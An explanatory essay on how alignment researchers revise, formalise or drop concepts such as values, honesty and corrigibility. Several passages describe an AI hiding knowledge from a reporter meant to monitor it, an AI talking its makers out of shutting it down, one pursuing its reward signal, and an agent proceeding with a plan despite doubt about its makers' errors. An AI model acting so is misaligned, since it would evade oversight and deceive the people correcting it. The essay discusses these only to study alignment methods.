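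People also stop investigating too early. In Newcomb's problem, you can take just a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. People who take just the closed box tend to end up much richer, yet a standard argument says that taking both is rational because the contents are already fixed. Most people who notice this oddity move on or dismiss the problem as impossible. Benson-Tilsen speculates that timeless decision theory, which recommends taking just the closed box, grew out of noticing that the oddity pointed to a better idea of rational choice.

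He names another trap, "Wittgenstein's tarpit", after the philosopher of language Ludwig Wittgenstein. Asking what "flaw" means is part of the method, but in the tarpit a critic denies that the word means anything. The critic then rejects every explanation because it uses other words, whose meaning is supposedly just as doubtful. A researcher can reasonably ask the critic for a case where the doubt would make a difference, just as the chess program is a case where the difference between two meanings of "flaw" matters. If there is no such case, the researcher can go back to work.

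Benson-Tilsen calls the method "not sophisticated or tested" and says it is just the first obvious thing to try. The history of functions gives it mixed support. Mathematicians had to change several concepts, but they were working on problems about vibrating strings and heat, and could see from those problems which changes helped. A researcher revising a hundred concepts about minds has fewer problems like these to check the changes against.

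### Continuing the method for "values"

In *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025), Benson-Tilsen takes up one of the listed concepts, values, and calls the present version of it a promissory note. A researcher who asks what values a mind should have, so that people can determine its ultimate effects, is betting that "values" is a good place to start. She expects revising the concept to eventually produce concepts that help answer the question.

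Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a concept, which is how someone currently understands a thing, from an idea, which also includes the concepts that came before it and those that will replace it. For example, Euler and Dirichlet had different concepts of a function but were working on the same idea. Benson-Tilsen wants to follow the idea of values, so he puts off saying exactly what counts as a value. He keeps several provisional concepts that together mark out a region, because he thinks settling on one would stop the idea from growing.

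Benson-Tilsen's examples show how different these concepts can be. Someone who values a friend recognizes him in the street and has habits and skills that work best when he is around. If she lost all of these, it is hard to see how the friendship would still exist, so valuing him isn't one separable part of her mind. A commitment to parliamentary government is more self-contained. It is also not naturally a ranking of possible worlds, since people who hold it want a parliament to settle questions nobody has raised yet. He argues that such a commitment lasts only if it extends to new ways of thinking, just as a parliament that can't understand a powerful technology will lose control to whoever can.

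He calls elements like this commitment "transsystemic", because they point from inside a mind to things beyond it, and says they complement provisional elements. Curiosity is another example. Curiosity about ants may lead you to investigate them and revise your concepts of them. This adds to the earlier essay, which says little about what drives revision.

The post is better at unpacking the concept of "values" than at replacing it. Benson-Tilsen's criterion for success is that the resulting concepts help people specify what a mind will do, but he doesn't say when a researcher should conclude that a provisional concept won't lead to better ones and start from a different concept.

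### The cost of so much doubt

A LessWrong commenter on *Provisionality* agreed that almost everything is provisional, even mathematics, which depends on its axioms, but objected that "nobody can live that way", because factoring this doubt into every thought would take a huge amount of extra calculation. The commenter proposed a solution from programming, which is to keep the doubt behind stable abstractions, separate from everyday reasoning, and add a single reservation: "unless I'm wrong about everything".

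Programmers call this encapsulation. They let the rest of a program use one part only in a few fixed ways, so they can rewrite the inside of that part without touching anything else. The year-2000 problem shows how much work this can save. Many old programs stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers could repair a single routine if it handled all the dates, but if hundreds of programs read the digits directly, they had to find and repair every one.

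Concepts can work the same way. A mathematician whose proofs relied only on each input having one value could have moved from Euler's concept of a function to the modern one without redoing the proofs. Few mathematicians were that careful. MacTutor quotes Hermann Hankel, who complained in 1870 that mathematicians defined functions in several different ways or not at all, and that "everybody deduces from his concept conclusions that are not contained in it".

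Encapsulation fails when a revision changes how the rest of someone's thinking can use the concept. For example, after Einstein, nobody could say whether two distant events were simultaneous without specifying a frame of reference, so physicists also had to change the reasoning that relied on simultaneity. Diasystemic novelty is a problem for the same reason. If a person's values are spread through her habits, skills and memories, there is no single part of her mind to put behind an abstraction.

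A general reservation such as "unless I'm wrong about everything" is also too vague, because it doesn't distinguish conclusions that depend on many concepts from those that depend on few. Suppose an argument uses twenty concepts and each has, independently, a 5% chance of being inadequate. The chance that all twenty are adequate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the argument probably contains at least one inadequate concept. If a conclusion depends on only two of them, the chance that both are adequate is about 90%. Recording which conclusions depend on which concepts would distinguish these cases, and would add little work until one of the concepts changed.

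An AI that set the doubt aside could fail to be corrigible. *Ah Motiva 2* describes an agent that finds a plan, judges it good, and then considers that both the plan and the judgement may result from its makers' mistakes. If the agent treated this possibility as a small, constant reservation, it would go ahead with the plan. To be corrigible, it has to let the doubt affect what it does, at least when the stakes are high, even though this takes extra calculation.

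Human researchers can be more selective. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, Benson-Tilsen advises them to alternate between details and large questions, and to treat their answers to the large ones as provisional. He says they should question key assumptions early and often, because while they hold a wrong one they miss a whole area of investigation. But he warns them against raising the easiest doubt, such as asking what alignment even is, to avoid learning what others in the field have already worked out.

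## When to fix a definition

Researchers who question a concept usually hope to find a better one, often with a mathematical definition. Alignment researchers call this kind of work deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, introduced the term in the institute's research update and described it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

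### What deconfusion is for

Soares gives infinity as an example. When he was ten, he wondered how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Soares was a worse mathematician than they were, but by twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700. On Cantor's account, two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members. Adding eight things to an endless list doesn't change its size, because every old item can move down eight places to make room. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. If you remove all the whole numbers from the whole numbers, nothing is left, but if you remove only the even ones, which are just as numerous, infinitely many are left.

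The example also shows that people can pass a clear understanding on to others, and that this is much easier once someone has written it down precisely. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about electricity and magnetism, but he needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to convey them. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, according to Soares, expressed it in three lines of mathematics.

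MIRI did not expect this research to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AGI. It wanted the people who eventually build one to understand the problem clearly, and Soares thought nobody could yet state it precisely. For example, some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world. A program that plays Go reasons only about a board, so in a sense we needn't worry about it taking over the world, however fast its computer. It is harder to say what reasoning about the real world requires. It can't require an accurate idea of physics, because ancient people reasoned well without one. Perhaps the system must contain a small representation of reality, but Soares couldn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't.

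In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish this case for studying agency from more ambitious ones, which require a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch or to predict what any agent will do. Deconfusion could help even if it never produces such a theory. They also report an objection from Richard Ngo, who argued that other research, such as machine learning safety, makes people less confused too. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a working system to help align it. Shah's objection gives researchers a reason to want mathematics eventually, even if they can make progress without it.

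Deconfusion and provisionality both start from distrust of inherited concepts. Someone doing deconfusion hopes to reach lasting clarity, but an essentially provisional concept will need revising however clear it becomes.

The two ideas are more compatible than this suggests. Cantor's concepts ended the nonsense about infinity plus eight, and it hasn't come back. But they also gave mathematicians the modern notion of a set, one of Benson-Tilsen's examples of a concept that never becomes final. A concept can therefore bring lasting clarity to some questions while staying open to others, which fits the concession in *Provisionality* that scientific progress makes some ideas less provisional. And not everyone who does deconfusion expects to find a final concept. Rice and Manheim quote Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, who wrote in 2018 that he didn't think there was a true rationality out in the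 world, but that AI safety looked fairly hopeless while people were so confused about rationality.

### Keep it, formalise it or drop it

In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen writes that a researcher whose pretheoretical concept isn't yet good enough can keep using it as it is, formalise part of it, or throw it away.

Leaving a concept informal keeps it flexible, so it might still turn out to do everything people hope it will. But people then use it ambiguously and inconsistently, which makes it hard to build a long argument on it. A partial formalisation can support a longer argument, but it leaves something out, which may be what made the concept worth formalising.

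Discarding a concept is sometimes right. Alignment researchers lose little by dropping "anger", because nobody should try to align an AI by making sure it never experiences anger. They would lose more by dropping "wanting", because they would have to give up every approach that relies on it. Even then, they might still be confused, because the most useful AI systems will probably choose actions for their consequences, and researchers would still have to explain what determines which consequences a system pursues.

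Researchers who avoid a concept they need may rebuild half of it under other names. Benson-Tilsen compares this to Greenspun's tenth rule, a programmers' joke that any sufficiently complicated program in C or Fortran contains a slow, buggy version of half of Lisp, a more expressive language. If a team bans the word "goal" and talks about the states a system "tends towards", the team will soon need to distinguish states the system drifts into from states it would work to restore if someone disturbed them. That distinction brings back much of what "goal" meant.

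### How a plan for honesty became something else

Benson-Tilsen's dialogue about honesty shows how a partial formalisation can go wrong. In it, Ḥaḥam proposes to align an AI by making it honest. People would ask the AI what its planned actions would do and how sure it is that it knows all the main effects. They would then reject every plan whose main effects aren't confidently known to be good.

Rasha objects that this only filters plans. Unless something already directs the AI towards plans people would like, all its plans with large effects will be bad. The filter will reject them all, and the AI will be aligned only in the sense that it does nothing significant. Ḥaḥam answers that people could also ask the AI what it is trying to do, and correct that. Rasha points out that this is harder, because designers can test reports about the effects of actions more easily than reports about what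 an AI wants.

When Rasha asks how to make the AI honest, Ḥaḥam suggests training a separate reporter system to find where the AI stores various facts. If the AI is guiding a mouse through a maze, designers know where the cheese is and can check the reporter's reports about it, but they can't check reports about ideas no human has had. Ḥaḥam hopes that accurate reporting is a simple enough notion to carry over to those ideas, and that the reporter can be much weaker than the AI because it can copy the AI's ideas. Rasha replies that the reporter would still have to understand the ideas and explain them to people who lack the concepts, which takes a lot of general intelligence. Aligning the reporter would then raise much of the original problem again.

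Acting on the reports could make things worse. Suppose designers delete everything the reporter identifies as knowledge of how to manipulate people. If the AI still has a use for that knowledge, it will tend to develop the knowledge in forms the reporter doesn't detect.

The intuition that Ḥaḥam lost, that an honest speaker reports from the same viewpoint they plan from, also assumes a unified mind. Such a mind either always acts as if a proposition is true or always acts as if it is false, so an accurate report of its beliefs would cover everything it acts on. If an AI has one body of knowledge that a reporter can read and another that guides its plans, even a perfectly accurate reading of the first could miss the plan. A definition of honesty that captured the original hope would have to address this unity, which a measure of how accurately a reporter reads off facts does not do.

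Ḥaḥam could reply that he knows his idea of honesty is provisional, and that working on concrete problems will make it clearer. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but he thinks Ḥaḥam has lost track of his original goal and so can't tell that he is barely moving toward it. Calling the concept provisional doesn't help Ḥaḥam if he no longer compares the current version with his reason for wanting it.

One made-up dialogue can't show how often researchers make this mistake. Benson-Tilsen adds that the researchers who proposed ELK ("eliciting latent knowledge"), a real proposal like Ḥaḥam's, seem perfectly aware that these concepts are problematic.

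### How soon to use mathematics

Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, wrote two of the 2021 posts listed on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page. He warns against obsessive formalisation, in which a researcher rushes to a mathematical definition and then studies the definition instead of the concept. He admits he did this when he tried to define what it means for a system to be directed at a goal.

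Shimi thinks that people always clarify a concept for some application, even if only to satisfy their curiosity, and that the application decides how much formality they need. Putting a concept into a program requires a complete definition, but discussing a risk without talking nonsense may not. He warns that mathematicians' taste for elegance can mislead, because an elegant definition may omit a crucial detail, but he advises philosophers and social scientists to try more mathematical models, since they are already suspicious of formalisation.

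One commenter replied that once someone has fully clarified a concept, formalising it should take little extra effort, and that someone who can't do it is probably still confused. On this view, formalisation is a useful check even when no application needs it. Shimi agreed that complete clarity should make a mathematical definition possible, but he thought most of the field's valuable concepts, such as deception, had been useful long before anyone reached that point. Their views ended up close, since researchers can use formalisation to check whether a concept is finished and still work with unfinished ones.

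John Wentworth thinks most of the value in research like this comes from finding the right way to operationalise a vague concept, which means turning it into something people can measure or prove things about. In his view, some people make the mistake of staying abstract and never operationalising anything, while others do it too early and settle for an ad hoc definition.

In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, Wentworth illustrates an ad hoc definition by imagining that the statistician Karl Pearson proposes to measure how much information one quantity contains about another by the square of their correlation. This works well enough for an ordinary noisy thermometer on an engine. But suppose the engine is equally likely to be ten degrees too cold, normal or ten degrees too hot, and a sensor shows how far off the temperature is but not in which direction. The correlation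 between the temperature and the reading is exactly zero, because a reading of ten is as likely to mean "too hot" as "too cold". Yet a reading of zero tells the engineer the exact temperature, and a reading of ten rules out one of the three possibilities. The measure Claude Shannon later developed correctly gives the sensor about 0.92 bits of information, out of the 1.58 bits needed to know the temperature.

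To avoid such mistakes, Wentworth looks for at least three uses of a concept, as different as possible, and seeks a definition that suits them all. He compares this to triangulating a point on a map. He thinks researchers should do without definitions until they are ready to do mathematics. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* (2024), he says that someone who defines a term in non-mathematical writing is probably making a mistake and should give a few examples instead.

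Shimi doubted that there is always a right way to operationalise a concept. Wentworth answered that when there isn't, the concept was usually confused to begin with. Another commenter asked whether this assumes that everything important has a finite description. If Benson-Tilsen is right about sets, even a clear concept may have no final definition, so failing to find one doesn't immediately show that the concept is confused.

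### Testing a concept by attacking plans

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a game, taken from the ELK proposal, that helps researchers find out which concepts need defining. Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe, stating every assumption. Breaker looks for a plausible case in which an assumption fails, or in which all the assumptions hold and the plan still ends badly. Builder then repairs or replaces the plan. The players are cooperating, so Breaker tries to find objections that rule out many similar plans at once.

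Demski thinks the words that need deconfusion are the ones that keep getting in the way, such as "optimisation", "agent" and "values". The game also suggests when to formalise them. Early on, both plans and objections are informal. If Breaker can find only fiddly technical faults, the plan is plausible on its own terms, and the players need more precise definitions to judge it. Ḥaḥam's plan didn't reach that stage, because Breaker could still ask, "What if the part that answers our questions isn't the part that makes the plans?" A more exact measure of the reporter's accuracy would not answer that question.

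Demski doubts that researchers always need Wentworth's True Names, which have to hold up under powerful optimisation. His example is a quantiliser, a proposed AI that limits its own optimisation. It ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might choose, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If the trusted source would cause a catastrophe with probability *ε*, the quantiliser does so with probability at most *ε*/*q*. With *q* at one tenth and *ε* at one in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000. As *q* shrinks, the AI optimises harder and the guarantee gets weaker. The designers know how much optimisation is too much without needing an exact definition of "catastrophe". This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on provisional concepts, because it shows that people can sometimes set safe limits on a concept's use before they can define it.

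A commenter objected that the game encourages researchers to treat speculative dangers as established and to contort their plans to avoid them. For example, Breaker might say that an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds could learn to pursue the reward signal instead. The commenter thought researchers should investigate when this would happen, partly through experiments, before abandoning simple training methods. Demski replied that Builder can give exactly that answer, and that players can return to plans they had dismissed. The objection matters less when researchers use the game to test concepts, because an imagined case is often enough to show that a word is ambiguous, even though it can't show what an AI will learn from training.

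In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen recommends playing this game five or ten times as much as people otherwise would. A newcomer might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those too. He suggests starting with complete plans for a safe and useful AGI, because someone who works on only one part can move the hard problem into another part without noticing. When a plan fails, he advises researchers to draw a bold general conclusion, such as "no plan can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it.

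He also tells them to doubt their concepts, even ones as basic as truth and goodness, and to notice when they are hoping an idea is good because it would bring them funding or collaborators. Benson-Tilsen says he offers this advice without evidence. The advice about complete plans has the clearest supporting argument, since Demski independently points out that nobody can be confident a solution to one isolated problem will fit into an overall plan.

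### A formal theory of concepts

Researchers could time their definitions better if they had a general account of what makes one set of concepts better than another. Sam Eisenstat, whom Benson-Tilsen credits with the basic notion of provisionality, has proposed a mathematical account called condensation. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk whose clerks answer a known list of questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

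Suppose the answer about fluids takes 30 pages, the answer about animal populations takes 20, and both need the same 50 pages on differential equations. If each notebook contains its own copy of the shared material, a clerk who gets both questions carries 150 pages. If the shared material has its own notebook, the clerk carries 100, and a clerk who gets only one question carries no more than before. Organising the answers well therefore means treating differential equations as a useful concept. Eisenstat proved that when two people organise the same answers nearly perfectly in this sense, their concepts approximately correspond.

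This result supports the hope that some definitions are better than others for reasons beyond taste. But it assumes a given list of questions. A new question can require a new notebook, so concepts that are right for today's questions may still be provisional. Demski also notes that the theory doesn't account for how much computation it takes to use the notebooks, and that nearly perfect organisation isn't always possible.

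Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, says the theory needs examples that are less artificial. In one of his examples, each observation combines the results of rolling several biased dice, and the concepts are the biases of the dice. He also considers a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by chance at each step. Two people might summarise the same walk by recording its position at different moments. Their concepts then don't match one to one, but you can approximate each of one person's concepts from a few of the other's. Nobody has yet used the theory to settle what an agent or a value is.

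### Signs of bad timing

For now, researchers have to judge a definition by what happens when they use it. A definition probably came too early if something can satisfy it without giving them what they wanted from the concept. They can check this most easily by writing down what they want beforehand. If Ḥaḥam had written "if the AI is honest, it can't hide any of its planning", he could have seen at once that an accurate reporter didn't guarantee this. Another bad sign is that people keep relying on something their definition denies. An engineer who says that the sensor carries no information, but looks at it every morning, should change her definition.

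A definition is overdue when people agree on a sentence but disagree about what follows from it. Suppose two researchers both say that a corrigible AI accepts correction. Each could write down separately whether an AI is corrigible if it lets its makers shut it down but talks them out of wanting to. If their answers differ, they should define the word before they argue about how to build such a system. A definition is also overdue when a plan survives every objection because its key word changes meaning each time. In either case, the researchers can fix a definition for that one argument and leave the concept open elsewhere.
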